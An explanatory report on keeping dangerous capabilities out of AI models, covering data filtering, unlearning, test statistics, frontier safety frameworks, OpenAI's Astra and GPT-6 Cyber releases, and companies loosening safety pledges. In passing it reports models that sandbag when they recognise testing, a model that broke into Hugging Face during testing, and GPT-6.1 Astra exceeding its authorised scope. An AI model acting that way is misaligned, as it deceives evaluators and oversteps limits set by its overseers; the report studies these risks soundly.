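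It is unclear whether the 50,000 harmful documents left behind would matter. The retraining attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about half as many documents, each twice, and the filtered models withstood it. That is reassuring for models with 6.9 billion parameters, but leading models are much larger, and a larger model can learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from snippets in English documents. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

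Deliberate sabotage also shows that a tiny fraction of the training data can affect a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report, in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, that as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. Planting a simple habit this way is probably much easier than teaching a model virology.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Stricter filtering could compensate, because a large enough model can learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text, but it also made their models worse in general.

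A company may discover these problems only after weeks of pretraining, and may have to start again to correct them. Adding knowledge back is easier. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model, then train a copy on the missing material for users it trusts. They expect this to be fairly cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. That difference depends partly on the attacker not having the data, so the company has to guard the discarded documents as well as the model.

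### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. A model that wasn't trained on text about a particular mutation can't easily predict the mutation's effects, but it doesn't need specialised facts to produce rude text or to try to comply with a harmful request. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering may be better at preventing help with weapons than at preventing offensive text.

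Programming is a hard case because useful and dangerous skills are learned from largely the same material. Even if a developer removed every hacking manual, the model would still learn how programs handle passwords and memory from ordinary code, and how they go wrong from bug reports. To remove attack skill thoroughly, the developer would have to discard much of what makes the model a good programmer. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness.

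Persuasion is harder still to filter out, because people try to persuade each other in advertisements, sermons, court judgments and product reviews. A filter for persuasive writing would remove a large part of what people write. The filter also might not work, since the models in the persuasion experiments changed minds mainly by making factual claims.

Rathi and Radford point out a related weakness, which is that their classifier recognises text about a subject, and this isn't always the text that teaches the skill. A statistics textbook may help a model plan a dangerous experiment more than a news report about an epidemic would, but the classifier is more likely to flag the news report because it mentions a disease.

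Filtering can also affect how a model refuses. Some researchers have found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxic requests. Rathi and Radford got a better result for medicine. After they trained their models to decline medical questions, the model with token removal declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

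The researchers think that a model trained with token filtering learns to tell subjects it has studied from subjects it hasn't. This helps it refuse a whole subject, but not distinguish between topics within one. The filtered models had trouble telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a company that wanted its model to discuss neurology but refuse infectious disease would need another method.

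### Leaving out tasks and rewards

Leaving an exercise out of post-training is simple. The team removes it from the list and checks that no other exercise rewards the same behaviour. It should also check any training text written by other models, because the model could pick up the skill through distillation.

A developer usually loses little by leaving out a skill that few customers want. The main problem is that training on permitted tasks may produce the skill anyway, as happened with hacking. A developer can measure this effect by training two copies of the same model, one with the suspect tasks and one without, and comparing how well they perform the skill.

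Suppose the original model succeeds at 10% of attack tasks, the copy with the exercises at 30%, and the copy without them at 26%. Leaving out the exercises would have prevented only 4 of the 20 percentage points of improvement. The developer would then have to remove more of the programming practice or accept that its rule doesn't keep the skill out. If the copy without the exercises had stayed at 11%, leaving them out would have prevented nearly all the improvement.

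This comparison requires paying for the same round of training twice. A team can save money by running the comparison on a smaller model, but the larger model may transfer skills between tasks more easily.

### Restricting tools and autonomy

Connecting a filtered model to a search engine may restore part of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats and asked their filtered models each question with and without a summary of the scientific paper that contained the answer. The models did well when they had the summary.

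O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the model might add little uplift. This argument is more convincing when the person needs one fact from one paper than when they need to find and combine information from a hundred papers. In the second case, the model may save months of work even if all the papers are public.

Besides limiting a model's autonomy, a developer that hosts its own model can control which documents the model can access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. A vaccine researcher could then use the same filtered model as everyone else, but with papers that aren't available to other customers.

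The developer can easily correct mistakes in these limits. But like other use restrictions, they are also easy to relax, and they don't bind anyone else who has the model's parameters.

### Building a narrower model

For some jobs, a developer can avoid training a general model. A company that wants to sort support tickets doesn't need a system that can discuss virology. If it trains a small model on tickets alone, it has very little to filter out.

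Narrow models can also perform better on specific tasks. To build their filter, Rathi and Radford needed software to identify whether a word such as "virus" referred to medicine or computer security. A pair of 61-million-parameter models trained on educational web pages did this better than a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

The drawback is that a company needs a separate model for each job, and none of them can help with an unexpected request. Customers who want a single assistant for email, code and travel plans will probably choose another company's product.

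A narrow model isn't necessarily safe, either. A model that only does biological design can still be very useful to a weapons programme. Its developer should also filter the training data, for example by leaving the genomes of dangerous viruses out of a model for designing industrial enzymes. This filter will probably make fewer mistakes than one for web pages, because genomes are usually labelled with the organism they come from. But harmless viruses have much in common with dangerous ones, so the model may still learn something about the dangerous ones. And if the developer publishes the parameters, others can train the model on the omitted genomes.

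### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to an existing model. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, a leading unlearning method that trains the model further on two collections of text. RMU pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when the text covers the unwanted subject, so that the model can't process it properly. It keeps the activity close to its original state when the text covers other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which redirects the internal activity that unwanted material produces.

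These methods cost far less than training a new model, and they did well in ordinary tests. On multiple-choice questions about biological threats, circuit breaking suppressed correct answers slightly better than filtering. It also stopped the model from using a dangerous passage that someone supplied, which filtering couldn't do.

However, the suppressed skill often returns. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse current unlearning techniques. The training text doesn't even have to cover the dangerous subject. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A customer could therefore remove the protection by accident while adapting a model to its business.

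Unlearning is most useful as an extra layer of protection in a model that the developer hosts and nobody else can retrain. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better against several attacks than either did alone. But none of their models withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant passage.

### What should count as unlearned

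Researchers disagree about what a company must show before it can claim that a model has unlearned something. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the word "unlearning" is used for two aims. Untraining removes the effect of particular examples, as when a person asks a company to delete her data. Unlearning removes the whole behaviour or concept that the examples represent.

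Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents about a pathogen, then picks 100 of them to remove. Perfect untraining would produce a model like one trained without those 100, but it would probably still contain nearly all the information about the pathogen because of the other 900. The developer would need perfect unlearning to get a model like one trained on none of the 1,000.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of precisely specified data. They compare the altered model with one retrained without that data. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between probabilities. In one common version, every set *R* of possible models must satisfy

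Pr(altered model is in *R*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(retrained model is in *R*) + δ

and the same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the models apart. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier with one model than with the other.

They call the removal of hazardous skills "suppression", because someone has to set a policy on what to remove. A company that wants a model to forget how to make bombs has to decide whether that includes general chemistry. They also criticise tests that count any wrong answer as forgetting, since a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score. The supposedly forgotten knowledge often reappears when someone rewords a question or asks it in another language.

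By contrast, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, reject a model retrained without the unwanted data as the standard for unlearning. Even a model that never saw certain data may produce the unwanted output by generalising from other data. Two models with nearly identical parameters can also behave quite differently, and a company could forge a training history to show that it never used the data. They prefer a statistical guarantee about outputs, such as a limit on the probability that the deployed model will produce harmful content.

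Alkhatib and colleagues are right that, for a capability-avoidance rule, whether a model has a skill matters more than where the skill came from. A company that deletes every suspect document but ends up with a model that can design a pathogen has broken its promise. However, their kind of guarantee assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the test. An attacker will deliberately choose different ones and, if the parameters are available, may also retrain the model.

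The company should therefore say how hard someone could try to elicit the skill without succeeding, including through prompting, tools and a stated amount of further training. If it has shown only that the model no longer answers certain questions, it should claim only that it has suppressed the answers.

### What no success in 100 attempts proves

If a model fails a dangerous task in all of 100 independent attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 3%. A model with a success rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^100 chance of failing every attempt, and that chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%.

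The upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts. Testers need about 300 attempts without a success to get the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to get it down to 0.1%.

A 3% success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can easily try again. At that rate, about 30 of 1,000 automated hacking attempts would succeed, but few people could repeat a laboratory procedure that many times.

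The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers try each of ten tasks ten times, and the model always gives much the same answer to the same task, they learn little more than they would from ten attempts. If all ten fail, the upper limit is about 26%.

The limit also applies only to the methods the testers used. Suppose an attacker with better prompts and software would succeed ten times as often as the testers. A 3% limit for the testers would then be a 30% limit for the attacker. More attempts with the same weak prompts wouldn't correct this, so testers should spend part of their budget on improving their prompts and software before they start measuring the success rate. Some recent models have also shown signs of recognising when they are being tested, and such a model might deliberately perform below its ability.

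Testers can check their methods by using them on a similar model known to have the capability. If that model fails too, the test can't detect the capability. Rathi and Radford ran into this problem when their smaller unfiltered models did so badly on medical questions that the scores couldn't show whether filtering had any effect, so they had to use their largest models for those tests.

A test can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard set of four-option questions about biological threats, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and had their own models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

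Testers can also train the model on the missing subject and measure how quickly it improves. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the unlearned model improved almost immediately, while the filtered models improved more gradually. A sudden recovery suggests that unlearning suppressed most of the knowledge without removing it.

### When a thorough test builds the capability

As mentioned earlier, testers who measure relearning thoroughly may build the model the rule forbids. Their training data may be even more dangerous than the model, because it is a compact, well-organised collection of the relevant material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed, even though their experiments used only a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge.

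The test model may also be dangerous in ways the testers didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Testers shouldn't assume that a model trained for one harmful task will behave normally on other tasks.

Testing on a harmless subject avoids much of this risk. A developer can filter medicine out of a model's training data, then teach it to the model, and learn how well the filter works without handling anything dangerous. But the experiment shows only that the method works on medicine. It may work differently on a skill that depends on fewer documents or overlaps more with permitted subjects.

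Testers can also limit how far they train the model. If the rule concerns a 10% success rate, they can stop once the model reliably passes 10%, without finding out whether more training could reach 60%. If it never passes 10%, they should report how much training they tried.

The following conditions are illustrative:

> We will test first with prompts, ordinary tools and harmless substitute tasks. We will train a model towards a forbidden capability only if the result could change a decision about a model we have or plan to build, and only if a reviewer outside the project approves. The plan must state the data, the maximum amount of training and the success rate at which we will stop. We will do this work on isolated machines with no access to real targets or laboratory equipment. Testers may not create new dangerous knowledge. They must delete the model, every saved copy and the training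 data within 30 days, and a second team must check the deletion. We will publish how much effort we used and what we found, but not a method that others could copy.

The condition about new knowledge rules out some tests. Nobody should design a more contagious pathogen to test whether a model can. For that capability, the developer has to rely on substitute tests, or on a government laboratory that already has permission to work with the dangerous material.

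The reviewer will sometimes refuse a test that would have been informative. The developer should then report that it did not find the capability, rather than that the capability is absent. It should also describe the test it didn't run, so that whoever decides on the model's release can account for the gap.

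## Safety frameworks and release decisions

Developers usually use a frontier safety framework to decide whether to release a model. Most frameworks let a developer build a dangerous capability if it adds safeguards, whereas an avoidance rule prohibits building it.

Suppose two companies each find that a partly trained model can take over a test network in 3 of 10 attempts. The first has promised not to build a model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts, so it has to stop training or go back to an earlier version, even if it has better filters. The second has promised only to add safeguards at this level, so it can secure the model's parameters, train the model to refuse attackers, and continue training. If the next version succeeds every time, the second company may need better safeguards, but it still doesn't have to stop.

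Staff at the first company will argue about whether the test measures attack skill, while staff at the second can agree that the model is dangerous and argue about whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders find the second question harder to check, and a company with a product waiting has a strong incentive to answer yes.

OpenAI's November 2026 statement proposing industry-wide limits, *People must remain in control of the future*, contains one principle that resembles an avoidance rule and one that makes progress conditional on safeguards. The first limits how far AI may exceed human intelligence, even if a system does exactly what people intend. Under the second, developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would let the limit on intelligence rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, so in practice it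 could end up working much like the second principle.

### Where frameworks reach back into training

Some frameworks restrict development as well as release. The clearest example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. OpenAI (2025) reaffirmed these commitments before the next summit, in Paris. However, they are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough may never have to forgo a model.

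OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set risk limits for both releasing and developing models. The company rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in each risk category, taking safeguards into account. It could release a model only if the score was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the score was high or lower. OpenAI could still lower a critical score to high or below by adding safeguards, without removing the dangerous capability.

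The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, dropped the low and medium levels. OpenAI now rates what a model can do before safeguards are added, by testing a variant that almost never refuses. A model rated High needs security controls during development, and if the rating is for hacking or biology, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It must then keep safeguards in place throughout development, even if it never plans to release the model.

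The second version is stricter about measurement but limits development less. Under the first, OpenAI had to stop development for as long as a model scored Critical after safeguards. Under the second, it has to stop only until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate, and it can then keep developing a model that stays at Critical indefinitely.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published plans for safety work and on reports on its models' risks, and it no longer includes a firm pledge to pause. Google DeepMind requires stronger protection of a model's parameters when the model reaches a capability threshold, and safeguards before release. According to Stix and colleagues, the company has also committed to assess abilities that could help a model "undermine human control".

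| Framework | Fields | Trigger | Effect on training | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks, as each company defines them | The company can't keep the risk below its own threshold | Do not develop the model | Do not deploy the model |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Score after safeguards | Continue only at high or lower | Release only at medium or lower |
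| OpenAI, 2025 | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | High or Critical ability before safeguards | High: security controls. Critical: halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, among others | Levels of ability, which the company assesses in its risk reports | No firm pledge to pause | Safeguards, with the remaining risk explained in the reports |
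| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI research; undermining human control | Capability thresholds | Stronger protection against theft | Safeguards and a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable |

None of the company frameworks lists autonomous weapons, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. A developer that wants to refuse to build either capability therefore needs a separate rule.

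OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May for legal purposes, covers smaller disasters. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the newer framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. A capability that could kill 500 people would count as a systemic risk under that framework, but it would not trigger a halt in training because it falls below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

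### The rewrite OpenAI announced

In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after warning that its Astra model might have reached that level, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks after making that promise, OpenAI rated Astra under the old version.

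OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by the end of November. On 10 November, it was not among the newest entries on the company's news page, *Safety*. OpenAI has instead announced new practices in separate posts. In September it published guidelines for "safety cases", structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

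Together, these practices may well be stricter than the 2025 framework. But OpenAI's promises about its next Critical model are spread across several posts, and it is unclear which post would take precedence if they conflicted. OpenAI could also quietly abandon a practice described only in a post, whereas if it dropped a rule from the framework, readers could at least compare the two versions.

### Six decisions

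A developer makes at least six decisions between planning a model and publishing its parameters. OpenAI's three stages combine some of them. The hacking rule drafted earlier, with a threshold of one complete attack in ten attempts on a test network, helps show what is at stake in each decision.

In the training plan, the company chooses data, tasks and rewards. The rule bars it from rewarding complete attacks or avoiding detection. As evidence, the company must record what each run will reward and use smaller models to forecast how much attack skill the permitted programming tasks will produce anyway. Refusing a run is easiest at this stage because it hasn't yet used any computing power. The company can also delay a run. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic says was unrelated to any safety incident.

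**Checkpoints** are saved copies of a partly trained model. The rule requires the company to test them and pause when one crosses the threshold, so the interval between tests matters. Suppose attack success rises steadily from 2% to 30% over a round of training. A company that tests only at the end finds out after it has built the capability. One that tests at four equal intervals sees 9%, 16%, 23% and 30%. If 16% is the first result above the threshold, it can pause there and go back to the 9% version. Real skills may rise less steadily, which is a reason to test more often. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests mainly before deployment, and adds one during development only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk.

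Outsiders may now see more of this stage. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get access to checkpoints, source code and training data, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will test, among other things, the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. An auditor of an avoidance rule would need much the same access and could similarly test the claim that training did not reward attacks.

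The arrangement has limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but it cannot request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so the assessors are not yet checking whether OpenAI should have built a particular capability.

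**Internal use.** Employees often work with a model before customers do. If the company has reached the threshold, the rule requires it to withhold the model from ordinary staff and reserve the capability for vetted defenders. As evidence, the company must provide the results of a full capability test with refusals switched off and a list of the systems the model could reach. Safety frameworks often cover internal use in little detail, as Google's does for manipulation. OpenAI's is better on hacking because it requires safeguards against a High-level model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

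An absolute ban on a capability rules out limited release, while the draft hacking rule allows it for vetted defenders. A company that limits release this way should show how it checked each customer, how well its safeguards worked against people who tried to break them, and what would lead it to withdraw access.

**General release.** The company has to assume that some customers are attackers. The draft rule requires it to withhold the capability from the general public, which it can do by releasing a model that either lacks the capability or refuses to use it. If the model lacks the capability, the company needs to show this with the tests for absence discussed in the previous section. If the model has the capability but refuses to use it, the company needs evidence that determined attackers can't get past the refusals, and it should say plainly that the model still has the capability.

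Before a company publishes a model's weights, it should test how capable the model becomes after an attacker has trained it further. OpenAI's framework treats publishing the weights as a change that can require new reports, and its tests should then include fine-tuning. Account checks and filters no longer count as safeguards once the weights are public. With hardly any safeguards left, the company has to decide whether it is willing for everyone to have whatever the model can do, so a framework and an avoidance rule lead to almost the same decision.

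### Why restricting access isn't enough

Even if a company restricts a model to a few careful customers, somebody might steal it, which couldn't happen if the company had never built it. For illustration, a 2% chance of theft each year would become nearly 10% over five years. Thieves may not need to copy the parameters, because they can distil a model with only an account, or a customer who will share one. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that want to distil its models.

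A model can also do damage before it is released. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, as Constantin reports, and OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Restricting outside access would not have prevented the break-in.

Restrictions also tend to loosen. On 5 November 2026, about two months after rating Astra Critical, OpenAI released another model with that rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real, so OpenAI deliberately strengthened the same capability. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the new model is better than Astra at most hacking tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse.

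CNA reports that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group in Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised attack testing and similar work. The same day, it gave every approved customer in that tier its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and it planned to give them all GPT-6 Cyber within weeks. These customers are all vetted professionals, but a restriction that OpenAI plans to relax so soon gives outsiders little lasting protection.

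There was a good argument for each step. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. It also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Some security researchers say OpenAI's access limits are too tight, because attackers can already use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A company will hear similar arguments about almost any useful capability, and they become more persuasive as rivals catch up. Anyone who relies on restricted access as a safeguard should expect that access to widen, and ask whether the capability would still be acceptable with ten times as many users.

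A company can't restrict access to a model again after publishing its parameters, so its safety assessment has to be right the first time. If it only hosts the model, it can repeat its tests after release, and if it finds a month later that its testers missed something, it can withdraw the model the same day. Once the parameters are public, the same discovery may mostly help attackers, who now know what to look for. Such discoveries are likely because people keep finding better ways to use old models. OpenAI itself treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do later.

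### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI is the first company to apply the highest level of its own safety framework to a model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level, called Critical, in hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, it said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

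OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September, in a single post, it rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. The release began two days later.

The evidence for the rating was fairly strong. Astra might have seen some of ExploitBench's answers in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws made public only between June and August. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on these, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

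OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, because its definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems and these examples cover only a few. It chose the stricter reading, even though this meant delays and extra work.

OpenAI released Astra to customers with restrictions, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned other users that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Safeguards can therefore inconvenience ordinary customers too, though much less than not having the model would.

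It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. The company paused some of Astra's training but continued smaller-scale work, and the promise lets development resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Its posts don't make clear when it did so. It is also unclear whether the promise took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, or only on 1 September. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI might have paused even without the framework.

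Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In September it had also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

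OpenAI released Astra even though it could break into well-defended systems, but shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the newer model might exceed its instructions. This makes sense for a framework built on safeguards, since a model that ignores limits undermines many of those safeguards. But the shelving is not an example of capability avoidance, because the reason for it was a tendency rather than a capability. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also solved AISI's Zero Energy network.

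### What an avoidance rule would have changed

A promise not to train models with rewards for attacks might have made little difference to Astra. Outsiders don't know whether Astra's training included such rewards, and attack skill can grow without them, as it did in Mythos Preview. If the promise covered specialised models, it would have prohibited GPT-6 Cyber. The draft hacking rule covers only general models, so it would have allowed GPT-6 Cyber for vetted defenders.

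A ban on building anything at the Critical level would have had a much larger effect. If doubt counted as crossing the line, OpenAI would have had to stop on 7 August and either go back to an earlier checkpoint or keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. It could have restarted the large run on 28 August only if it had good reason to think the result would stay below Critical. OpenAI would have had no Critical model for a thief to steal, and there would have been no GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla and the Linux maintainers would have had to wait for somebody else to find those flaws, and attackers might have found some first.

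A lower ceiling, such as a ban on models that complete a full attack in more than one in ten attempts, would have required OpenAI to stop earlier, at GPT-5.5. But Mythos Preview had passed that level a month before, so stopping would not have prevented the capability from being developed, and OpenAI would probably have fallen behind in programming.

For hacking, the Astra case supports a conditional rule more than an absolute one. Three changes to OpenAI's framework would have made the condition firmer while still letting the company have the model. First, doubt about whether a model is Critical would trigger the halt. Second, the halt would cover future versions and last until OpenAI had published the required safeguards and an outsider had checked them. Third, each later expansion of access would count as a new release decision and need its own evidence. Under these terms, the large run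 would probably have restarted some weeks after 28 August, and OpenAI would have had to justify any decision to give GPT-6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer with new evidence.

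## Keeping the rules under pressure from rivals and governments

Stricter conditions do little good if a company can delete them once they become hard to keep. Between January 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each removed or loosened published rules, making four such changes in total. Two allowed more military work, and the other two were responses to competition from less careful developers.

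### Limits on military work

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reports that the company then removed the words "military and warfare" without announcing it. The new policy banned using the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

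OpenAI mainly defended the change as a clarification. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* quotes the policy's change log, where OpenAI wrote that the update was meant "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". A spokesperson, Niko Felix, later said the company also made the change because it wanted to take on some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

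The second reason is more convincing, because the old rule was already clear about armies. It was also very broad and seemed to rule out helping an army with paperwork or computer security, so there was a reasonable case for narrowing it. But OpenAI could have listed the military work it would accept. Lucy Suchman, who studies the military use of AI, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone leaves room to support the command systems that direct them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thought the new policy put compliance with the law ahead of safety.

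The old ban may have had little effect, since OpenAI had declined the year before to say whether the company would enforce it. Both versions restricted only how the models could be used, so neither affected what the models could do.

Google's pledge went further because it covered design as well as use. In its 2018 principles, Google promised not to "design or deploy" weapons, other technologies mainly intended to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. It called the principles "concrete standards" and said it would still help armed forces with cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Another edition, Google's *AI Principles*, said the list of forbidden applications "may evolve".

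Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. They wrote that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". They said Google would keep to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks.

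Google already had a similar cost-benefit test in 2018, but it applied only to technologies likely to cause overall harm. Weapons were banned separately, with no exception for large benefits, so a manager who wanted to bid for a targeting contract had to show that the product wasn't a weapon. Since 2025, the manager has only had to argue that the product would do enough good, even if it is a weapon.

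Three US senators complained in a letter that Google's announcement never mentioned the removal, and asked whether the company was building weapons (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to the same announcement (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Google (2026) said the new principles reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

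The argument about democracies is a serious one, because someone who thinks democratic armies should have better weapons than their enemies has a reason to help build them. But Hassabis had also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which rested on the principle that a machine should not decide to kill. He and Manyika didn't say whether they thought competition had changed that principle, or why.

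### Safety pledges and careless rivals

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and meet the conditions described earlier. It must also share information to support its claim that it is still more protective than the other developer.

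OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model increases the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, said OpenAI was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone".

The conditions prevent the worst kind of race, in which each company undercuts the last, but they still let the least careful developer set the standard. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. Other companies with the same clause could do the same. Only the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase could prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

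Anthropic's change was larger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

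Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally." Its own plans include a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments," and regular reports on its models' risks.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

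- If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on leading models.
- Capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) says its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which means it can't show that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
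- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".
- Governments had moved slowly on safety and become more interested in competitiveness.

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

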